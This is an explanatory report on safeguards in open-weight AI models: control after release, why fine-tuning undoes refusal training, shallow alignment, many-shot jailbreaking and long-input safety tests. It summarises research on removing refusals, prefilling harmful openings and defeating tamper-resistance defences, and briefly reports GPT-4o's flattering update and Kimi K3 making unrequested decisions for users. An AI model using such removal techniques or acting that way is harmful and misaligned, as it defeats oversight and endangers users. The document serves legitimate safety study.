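# Safeguards in open-weight AI models: fine-tuning, long inputs and control after release

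## What a developer still controls after releasing the weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines the term only by whether the weights can be downloaded. It distinguishes the term from "open source", a label often applied to the same models, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training code. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

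*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes degrees of access to a model, from systems that a company keeps for its own staff to releases of weights, data and code together. An API falls between these. It lets customers send text to a model on the developer's computers and get text back without holding the model themselves. The developer's choice among these forms of access decides who has control afterwards, meaning who can set, restrain or change how the model behaves.

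### Weights and the software around them

A language model's weights, or parameters, are numbers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with the weight files and some freely available software has a working model. The files can be very large. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

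A developer sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights a little. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models. Models pick up most of their knowledge during pretraining, so this is also when a developer can leave dangerous material out of the text, which is called pretraining data filtering. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. One part of it, refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

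Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the weights in the same way the developer's own training did, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A hospital might fine-tune a model to handle its notes better, while someone else might do it to remove the refusals. Tampering is any change that weakens a safeguard, intentionally or not. The change can be to the weights or to the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to remove a safeguard while keeping the model's abilities.

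Most people use the weights through a serving layer, the software around the running model. This software usually puts a system prompt before each request, in which the operator tells the model what its job is and what to avoid. It may also pass the request, and later the answer, to a guard model, a separate classifier that checks for harmful content. Mistral, a French developer, published one called Shieldstral with open weights in August 2026. The serving layer can also keep logs, tie requests to accounts and close accounts that people abuse.

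Safeguards that run outside the model are not included in its weights, but a developer can publish a guard model alongside the main one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes such tools as very valuable to release but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, since that person decides which programs run.

### Who can switch each safeguard off

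What a developer still controls depends largely on what the person running the model wants. A willing operator wants the safeguards to work, perhaps because it serves the public or worries about its reputation. A determined remover will spend time and money to get rid of them. The table compares six safeguards in the developer's own service, under a willing operator and under a determined remover, and each cell names who can switch the safeguard off.

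| Safeguard | The developer hosts the model | An honest third party hosts it | Someone runs it who wants the safeguards gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data choices (dangerous material left out of pretraining) | The developer, by further training | The host, by further training; a search tool can also bring the material back in | The remover, who must supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere |
| Refusal training | The developer; also customers, where the developer sells fine-tuning | The host, possibly by accident while fine-tuning for another purpose | The remover, by changing the weights |
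| System prompt | The developer for its own text, customers for theirs | The host, which writes the prompt | The remover, who can leave it out |
| Guard model | The developer | The host, which has to install one first | The remover, who need not run one |
| Account monitoring | The developer | The host; the developer does not see the traffic | Nobody has to: there are no accounts |
| Withdrawal of the model | The developer alone; customers hold no copy | The host, by keeping its copy in service | The remover, by keeping the copy |

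Safeguards can also fail when the developer hosts the model. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models, and that people also misuse closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. But a developer that hosts its model has the means to notice misuse and respond.

When Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, it reported an average refusal rate of 96.6 per cent on harmful requests across three public tests, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. Mistral also warned that the guardrails on its API do not carry over to copies hosted by others, and that teams running the model themselves need their own. A host that downloads Large 4 therefore gets its refusal training but not Mistral's filters. Hosts also set their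 own terms of use. NVIDIA, for instance, offers DeepSeek's V4-Pro as a trial service under NVIDIA's terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model.

A willing operator can still have hostile users. Someone trying to misuse a company's chatbot can type anything into it but cannot reach the weights, the system prompt or the guard model, so the quality of the refusal training matters. If the same person downloads a copy, they fall in the last column, where refusal training is much easier to defeat because a little further training can undo it. Data choices are the only row in which the person removing the safeguard has to add something to the model rather than take something away.

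### Why release cannot be reversed

Tse and colleagues describe open-weight release as one-way, since a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. This is because each download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with the developer.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Customers had no copy of the faulty update, so they received the earlier version through the service. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and when Casper and colleagues wrote, it had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. OpenAI cannot take those copies back. Casper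 and colleagues do not claim that gpt-oss-120b had a fault like GPT-4o's, but if somebody found one, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and hope that people switched.

Retiring a model likewise ends the developer's own service but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek (2026) announced that two model names on its API would stop working after 15:59 UTC on 24 July 2026, a deadline that a company can enforce to the minute on its own servers. Mistral (2024) released Large 2.0 with open weights in July 2024 and retired it on 30 March 2025, meaning that Mistral no longer serves the model. Mistral's documentation still lists the weights and the memory they need. Ending a service can still make a model much less accessible, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

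An update to an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues note. A flaw in a popular base model can therefore remain in many products that other companies built on it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

The timing of the release is therefore the last decision a developer fully controls, and several companies have begun to delay the weights. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai launched the model in August 2026 and said it would release the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation. Z.ai gave a reason for caution in the model card, writing that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws had grown faster than the company expected. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, vetted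 security partners tested the model first, wider access and the API followed, and the weights came last. Mistral likewise offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and, according to iXBT, trained it for three more weeks before publishing the weights.

During a hosted trial before the weights are released, the developer has every power in the first column of the table. It can watch what people do with the model and retrain it before anyone else holds a copy. The developer learns less from the trial about attempts to remove the safeguards, because outsiders cannot modify the weights until they can download them. To find out what such attempts would achieve, the developer has to try removing the safeguards itself.

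After release, a developer still controls its own hosted version, the licence and the design of its next model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's licence lets users run, deploy, fine-tune and modify it, subject to conditions. But a developer that cannot see how people use a model will seldom learn when someone breaks them. Researchers are working on watermarks and fingerprints that would let a developer trace a modified copy to its source, though Tse and colleagues judge that both are harder to maintain in open weights than behind an API.

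### Long inputs in practice

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. It holds the system prompt, the documents, the conversation so far and any tool results. Mistral's Large 2.0 had a window of 128,000 tokens in 2024. Mistral now lists 1 million for Large 4, and DeepSeek lists 1 million for both of its V4 models and has made that the default across its official services. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports 1 million, though the company has since released the weights of a newer model, K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Smaller models have smaller windows, such as the 256,000 tokens that Mistral lists for Small 4. At a rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or several long novels.

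Operators typically load collections of documents into these windows, such as contracts or a company's accounts, and ask questions across all of them. They also load code bases so that the model can follow a change from one file to the next, and they run agents. In an agent, the model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as a web search or a command line and reading each result before it decides on the next step, so the input grows with every step. For one demonstration, a website on the history of a branch of the chip industry, Moonshot reports more than 2,800 web searches and page fetches and over 11,000 pages of material, far more than one window could hold. In another, K3 designed a small chip in an autonomous run of 48 hours. Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.3 allowed up to ten hours for some tasks and used the full million tokens in others.

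Long sessions can weaken the safeguards available to a willing operator. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a small problem or an unclear instruction during a task. It advises operators who need firm limits to write them into the system prompt or a similar instruction file. The operator then relies mainly on a short text near the start of an input that may grow a thousand times longer than that text. Refusal training also becomes less reliable over very long inputs. An operator who hosts the model can add a guard model to make up for some of this, but only if the guard model can handle inputs of the same length.

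### Benefits and risks of open weights

Some research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes, requires internal values that an API does not return. With the weights, outside auditors can also test a developer's claims, and red teams, who play the part of attackers, can use the same tools that real attackers would have. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Without the training data, however, outsiders cannot repeat a model's training or easily trace a behaviour to the text that caused it.

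Privacy is a more everyday reason, since a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to another company. PYMNTS mentions a speech model from Nvidia that transcribes calls on a single graphics processor, so banks can keep customers' recordings in-house. A local model also works without a reliable internet connection. Network defenders can adapt a model to their own systems and use it during an attack without waiting for a supplier.

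Adapting models serves people whom large companies overlook. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

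Owning a copy of the weights also protects a legitimate user from being cut off by a supplier or a government, for the same reason that a developer can't recall a dangerous model. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to use two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended its service for Fable 5, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the restriction. The restriction was temporary, but a foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight.

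Mozilla campaigns for openness and Z.ai sells services around its own open models, so both have reasons to emphasize the benefits. Some of the most appealing examples, especially the cassava model, also need only small models, while the debate over release is mostly about the strongest ones. Safety research and independence from suppliers are better reasons to publish the strongest models, because weaker ones would not serve those purposes.

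Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users who never alter weights, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the model's developer. Releasing a model's weights gives all four access at once. Hardware is a practical barrier for the largest models. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, to serve K3, and few private individuals have those. But once one capable team has stripped the safeguards and published the result, people without that skill can download it.

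Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer cannot see such use or block the user, and a local copy can produce text and images without the labels that a hosted service can attach. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control over AI systems off their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

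The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. A weak model adds little, while a model near the frontier may add a good deal. Small additions from successive releases can also build up to a large one.

Safety measures for these models therefore have two jobs. They must work for operators who want them, on inputs as long as those operators' work produces, and they must be hard enough to remove that they hinder someone determined to do so. For example, long-context safety training, which is refusal training on examples tens of thousands of tokens long, changes the weights. Every copy therefore includes it, which helps even a host that installs no other safeguards, but anyone with a copy can also try to train it away.

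## Why safety training can be undone and why it weakens over long inputs

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, before refusal training begins. Refusal training changes what the model does with that knowledge, and the usual method limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. This helps explain why a little further training can remove refusals and, in part, why refusals weaken on very long inputs.

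### The post-training objective

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, refusals among them. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint, training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model behind, and maximise, on average over many requests:

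reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of the probability the new model gave each answer minus the logarithm of the probability the starting model gave it. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model favours text that the starting model would rarely have produced. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

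In the best possible solution to this trade-off, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), so training reweights answers that the starting model could already write. Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request 70 per cent of the time and refuses 30 per cent of the time, a refusal earns one point more than compliance, and β is 0.2. The odds of refusal then rise by a factor of e^5, about 148, and the model refuses 98.5 per cent of the time. If all the harmful answers earn the same reward, their probabilities shrink by the same factor, so accurate harmful instructions keep the same advantage over muddled ones. Real training only approximates this solution, and not every developer uses the penalty, but the example shows how a model can become much safer in use without losing any knowledge.

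Safety training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it. Someone who wants to undo the training therefore only has to make those answers more likely again, rather than teach the model the knowledge from scratch.

### Refusals in the first few tokens

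The KL penalty adds up over the tokens of an answer, so the change with the smallest penalty alters a few tokens and lets the rest follow. The obvious place for such a change is the opening of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, whose developers had released both the base version and the aligned (safety-trained) version. Given 330 harmful instructions, aligned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and aligned Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

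Qi and colleagues then started the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with a refusal and let the models continue. With the most effective opening, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary writing that text which starts with an apology and a refusal normally continues in the same way. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making models likely to open with a refusal.

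To find out whether the aligned models relied on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the difference between aligned and base models one token at a time. They took a harmful answer y to each request x and, at every position k, gave both models the request and the part of the answer before k. They then computed

KL(aligned(· | x, y before k) ‖ base(· | x, y before k)),

which compares the two models' predictions for the next token alone. The divergence was much higher at the first few positions than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted almost the same continuation as the model without safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

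Ordinary testing can miss the problem. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. In an extreme case, training could reduce the first probability to zero, so that the model passes every test that begins with a plain request, yet leave the model certain to continue the harmful answer once the first token is there. When the aligned models' answers already began with a few harmful tokens, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

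Qi and colleagues blame gaps in the training examples. People who write example answers don't write ones that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so the scoring system has little to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the training signal stays concentrated on early positions and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. The result covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

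To fill this gap, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They trained aligned Llama further on these examples, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. The harmful opening was left out half the time and otherwise ran up to 100 tokens. When answers began with five harmful tokens, harmful completions fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and with forty tokens they fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The retrained model also lost less of its safety during harmless fine-tuning, but deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data still undid its safety training.

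Llama-2 and Gemma-7B are old and small by current standards. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence. Newer measurements suggest that the depth of alignment depends on how a developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training material in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed unsafe tokens over the first 128 positions. In three models, the staged version produced about three times as much suppression in total, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment has usually faded.

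### How ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals

Someone who fine-tunes a model on new data usually minimises the sum, over all tokens in the new answers, of

−log(probability of the token, given the request and the tokens before it).

This loss is computed only on the new data. If the data contain no harmful requests, the loss doesn't change when the model stops refusing them, so training does nothing to preserve refusals.

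A model with one adjustable parameter, θ, illustrates this. Let S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The model does the new task correctly with probability S(2θ), refuses a harmful request with probability S(3 − 6θ), and answers an unrelated question correctly with probability S(2 − 0.1θ). Fine-tuning minimises −log S(2θ), which always falls as θ rises, so training raises θ from its starting value of zero.

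| θ | New task | Refusal of a harmful request | Unrelated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 4.7% | 87.0% |

An operator who checked only the new task and the unrelated ability would be satisfied with this result. If a second term of equal weight, −log S(3 − 6θ), is added to reward refusal, training stops near θ = 0.19, with refusal at about 86 per cent. The new task reaches only 59 per cent, because the two goals conflict directly when there is a single parameter.

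An operator who wants to preserve a model's refusals can add a term for this to the training loss, for instance by mixing refusals into the new data. Qi and colleagues tried a more targeted version, which keeps the probabilities of the model's first five output tokens close to their original values and constrains later tokens only loosely. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations had raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. With the constraint, the rate was 3.2 per cent, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma hardly lost any safety on the same data even without the constraint, so the damage varies between models. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can make its customers use this kind of training loss, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose their own.

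Fine-tuning on a harmless task likely interferes with refusal partly by changing the first few tokens of a model's answers. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful examples, the loss gradients were largest for these tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates. They suggest that a similar effect on the opening tokens may help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusal.

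*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even if it begins by moving the weights almost at right angles to the directions that safety depends on. In the paper's account, these directions are few, but a slight movement along them does great damage. A random update would barely move the weights along them. If refusals depended on 1,000 directions among 7 billion, only about one seven-millionth of the update's squared length would lie along those directions, on average. But the paper argues that fine-tuning does not move at random. The slope of the new loss changes as the weights move, and if its curvature has the right form, the path bends towards the sensitive directions. The drift along them then grows with the square of training time t. Since the damage grows with the square of the drift, it grows at least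 in proportion to t⁴ early in training, so doubling the training time multiplies that lower bound by sixteen.

The erosion that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only where their conditions hold. They assume, for convenience, that the starting model meets its safety goals perfectly, and their t⁴ result covers only a limited early stretch of training. Their experiments, on two models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, confirmed that sensitivity concentrates in a few directions. A score for how far the weights had moved along those directions mostly separated dangerous datasets from harmless ones, but it did not work clearly for LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They did not measure the bending itself, which would have taken too much computation. The theory gives a plausible reason why avoiding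 the sensitive directions at the start of training may not be enough, but the t⁴ law remains largely untested.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also looks for the cause in the model's geometry. It reports that a few harmless examples are enough to cause the collapse if they happen to pull the weights against the directions on which safety depends, but that the collapse also happens without such examples. Harmless fine-tuning left the internal representation of safety intact but disrupted the later layers that turn it into a refusal. The paper says safety training makes the relevant geometry flatter. This seems to conflict with the sharp directions that Springer and colleagues describe, though a surface can be flatter overall and still have a few steep directions.

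*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the idea that a model can hold internal information about whether its answer is harmful even when it doesn't refuse. The study inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal values there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly those values distinguished it from a harmless one. An operator who controls the serving layer could use them to stop the answer.

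### In-context learning and its power law

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. For instance, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word without being told to. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, study how the same ability affects refusals. If the input contains many exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, the model becomes more likely to answer the next one. A long context window has room for many such exchanges.

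The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a harmful answer, averaged over its tokens, so a falling loss means that the answer is becoming more likely. With n examples of the behaviour in the input, the loss roughly follows a power law:

loss ≈ C·n^(−α)

C is the loss after one example, and α sets how quickly further examples reduce it. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line that starts at log C and has a slope of −α. The loss reaches 1 when n = C^(1/α), where the model gives each harmful token a probability of roughly 37 per cent. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers began to appear at about this loss on one of their datasets.

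If C = 10 and α = 0.5, the loss reaches 1 after 100 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery put 256 examples at about 32,000 tokens, or 125 tokens each. At that rate, 100 examples would take up roughly 12,500 tokens.

| C | α | Examples until the loss reaches 1 | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 12,500 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 1,250,000 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of examples, which still fit easily into most current context windows. Halving α multiplies the number by a hundred, which is too many for even a million-token window. A developer who changed only C would have to raise it tenfold to get the same protection.

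Ordinary safety training has mainly changed C, the starting height of the line. Anil and colleagues, who described this weakness in 2024, found that fine-tuning against it raised C but left the slope, α, unchanged, as Ackerman and Panickssery report. This training increases the input length needed to overcome the model's safeguards, but a large enough window still allows an input that long. Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the slope, by training an 8-billion-parameter model on long runs of bad examples that ended in a proper refusal. They credit the range of input formats in their training examples for the different result. Evidently α is not fixed, but their model's window held only 8,192 tokens, less than a hundredth of what the largest open-weight models now accept, which leaves open whether the flatter slope would last over a million tokens.

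*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests why safety training might not change the slope. The paper treats the model as if it were inferring what kind of text it is continuing. The model starts with a probability for each kind, called a prior, and every example shifts those probabilities. Suppose the prior for "a text in which the assistant answers harmful questions" is one in ten and each example doubles the odds. The odds then reach even after about three examples. If safety training cuts the prior to one in a million, they reach even after about twenty, so making the prior 100,000 times smaller adds only about seventeen examples.

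Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that post-training had lowered the model's prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought that behaviour back. The model had never lost the ability to behave harmfully. Among the small models they trained on artificial data, the larger ones needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted behaviour.

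They acknowledge limits in their evidence. On real models, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as the simple power law and slightly worse than one other curve, so the fit doesn't prove that models reason this way. In the artificial setting, DPO affected more than just the prior, and it also lowered the small models' accuracy on the behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

### Dilution and short safety data

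The power law applies to inputs full of bad examples. An operator's contracts or code base normally contain no such examples, so if refusals also weaken over those inputs, something else must contribute.

One possible reason safety training weakens over long inputs is dilution. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which assigns weights to the tokens before each token. The weights add up to one, so each added token leaves less for the others. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens, each with 50 times the weight of an ordinary token. Among 10,000 other tokens, the prompt gets half of the total weight, but among a million it gets 1 per cent. To keep half among a million, each of its tokens would need 5,000 times the ordinary weight. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful request buried in a long document, which the model has to pick out before it can refuse.

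A real model has many attention mechanisms, and training can teach some of them to concentrate sharply on a few tokens, so the calculation describes a risk rather than a measured effect. The studies of in-context learning offer only indirect evidence. Arora and colleagues found that many models did worse near the end of their context windows, and left the last tenth out of their analysis. Length alone can therefore harm a model, but this doesn't show that dilution is the cause or that safety suffers more than other abilities. Ackerman and Panickssery also tested long conversations without bad examples, and their model gave no truly inappropriate answers, with or without the extra training. But the conversations fitted into 8,192 tokens, and some contained earlier refusals that could serve as good examples.

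The other explanation is that safety training examples are far shorter than the inputs a model receives in use. If a model has learned to refuse mostly from short requests, its training has not shaped how it responds to the same request after 500,000 tokens of source code. Qi and colleagues found a similar gap in outputs. Models that had never been trained to refuse partway through an answer mostly failed to do so until they were given examples.

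The explanation that safety data are too short has somewhat better support than dilution, but no direct proof. Ackerman and Panickssery showed that training on long inputs can make safeguards weaken less as inputs grow, and they suggest that even longer training inputs might help if the weakness returned at greater lengths. But their training inputs differed from ordinary safety data in content as well as length, so the improvement could have come from the bad examples they contained. A clean test would train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests, placed in short inputs for one copy and inside long harmless inputs for the other. Outsiders can seldom check how long a developer's safety data were, and Qi and colleagues could not retrain Llama-2 from the beginning because Meta had not published its alignment process. Measuring refusal at different input lengths can show how large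 the problem is, but doesn't by itself separate these causes.

### Whether tamper resistance can be guaranteed

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. One reason is that anyone who holds the weights can set them to any value and, in the worst case, can train a new model from scratch. The practical question is how close a defence can come to making its removal as much work as training a new model.

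*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that work by making fine-tuning slow. Fine-tuning lowers a model's loss in small steps. Where the loss surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so sharper curvature forces smaller steps and more of them. In the favourable case of a bowl-shaped surface, even the best method that uses only slopes needs a number of steps proportional to √L, where L is the sharpest curvature. Multiplying L by 10,000 then multiplies the number of steps by 100.

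A defender could also try to trap training in a poor local minimum or place the model far from the remover's target. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising, because poor local minima are rare and hard to find, and pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks. They therefore built a defence that sharply raises the curvature of the loss without changing the model's answers. At high enough strength, it stopped ordinary fine-tuning in their tests.

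They then proved that someone who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defence has raised the relevant quantity in the weights to M, making the model at most k times as large is enough to reduce that quantity to the k-th root of M. With M at a million, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. If the defender squares M, the remover can reach the same value as before by at most doubling k. In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing defences with strengths of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million required models about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the original. In the last case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

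The theorem gives an upper bound on the effort needed to remove the defence, but no lower bound. Rosati and colleagues think easier attacks on this family of defences are unlikely, but they do not prove it, and they concede that their own defence is not secure against someone who knows how it was built. They assume that the person removing the defence has full access to the weights. They do not consider people who train a new model or distil one (train a second model to copy the first one's answers), or attacks that work through the input alone. Including these would only make the defender's position worse.

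The proof's assumptions are more open to question. It needs a smooth loss, inputs of limited size, and network components that do not greatly amplify small changes. Rosati and colleagues argue that common models roughly satisfy these conditions, but they state the main theorem for a simple type of network and extend it to modern ones under further technical conditions. They also claim that their result covers every defence that works by slowing fine-tuning. This claim assumes that the curvature of the loss is the only useful thing to change, and that changing the weights is the only way to change it without limit. That seems reasonable for refusal training, where the model still has the dangerous knowledge and needs little change to use it again. It is less obvious for a model whose developer left the dangerous material out of pretraining, because that model may need to change much more.

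A defence that a determined expert can defeat can still be useful to an operator that wants to keep a model's safeguards. It would stop a hospital from accidentally removing a model's refusals while adapting it to the hospital's notes. Rosati and colleagues' version, however, blocks all fine-tuning, so the hospital could not adapt the model at all. They hope that later versions will block only some kinds of training. For real security, they point to hardware that verifies what it is running and encryption that restricts how people can use the weights. Either could limit who can run or change a model, but a developer that relied on such limits would give up part of what makes a model open-weight.

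## Experiments on safeguards in long inputs

Most safety tests give a model a short harmful request and check whether it refuses. When researchers surround the request with thousands of words of other text, many models become less safe, and guard models miss more harmful content. Length explains only part of this decline. The subject of the added text can matter just as much, and so can whether the model has to infer the harmful aim.

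### Harmful requests in long documents

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested 16 models on 1,543 harmful instructions, each paired with web documents on a related subject. (A separate training dataset has the same name.) The documents averaged 5,424 words per case. The instructions covered seven categories, including illegal activities, biased opinions and physical or mental harm, and asked for ordinary tasks such as summarizing, rewriting and answering questions. Crowd workers wrote three instructions for each set of documents, and the researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe answer, so the scores reflect hard cases rather than everyday use.

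Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 series, answered safely in more than 55 per cent of cases. The eight open-weight models scored from 12.3 per cent for Mistral-7B to 31.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. All 16 models scored much higher when they received the instructions without the documents, but these short-input scores predicted long-input scores poorly. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, came second among the open-weight models on short inputs, with 74.2 per cent, but second to last on long inputs, with 13.4 per cent.

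Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. A short case needed just one safe answer. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of giving a safe answer on each run, and the runs were independent, it would score 60 per cent on short cases and 36 per cent on long ones, even though its behaviour had not changed.

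The scoring can't explain the whole gap. If 13.4 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's long cases were safe both times, its average over the two positions was at most 56.7 per cent, even assuming every other case was safe once. That is far below 74.2 per cent. The same calculation leaves a gap for ten of the 16 models, although for three of those ten it is only about one percentage point.

A judge built from GPT-4o mini graded the answers and matched human labels on 92 per cent of a 500-answer sample. That is accurate enough to trust the large differences in scores. But the tested models date from around 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

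A newer group of models did far better when the harmful request was stated plainly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, six of them open-weight, on 100 harmful requests in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and social engineering. They presented each request alone and inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books. On average, 100 per cent of the models' answers were safe with no added text, 96 per cent at 16,000 tokens and 95 per cent at 64,000. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, however, the share fell from 100 to 55 per cent.

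An answer counted as "safe" here unless an automated judge gave it a 5, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how fully it met the harmful aim. Answers that gave partial help therefore counted as safe, as refusals did. The two studies also used different requests and surrounding text, so the higher safety scores don't show how much better the newer models would have done on Lu and colleagues' test.

### Related text and unstated aims

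To separate the effect of length from that of subject matter, Lu and colleagues took 400 of their cases and surrounded the instruction with random words, documents on a different subject or the original related documents, keeping the length the same. All four models they tested were least safe with the related documents, while random words and unrelated documents gave results similar to each other. If the models had only missed the instruction because the input was long, random words should have reduced safety about as much as related documents. Lu and colleagues suggest that related text may bring out harmful knowledge the model already has, even when the documents don't contain it.

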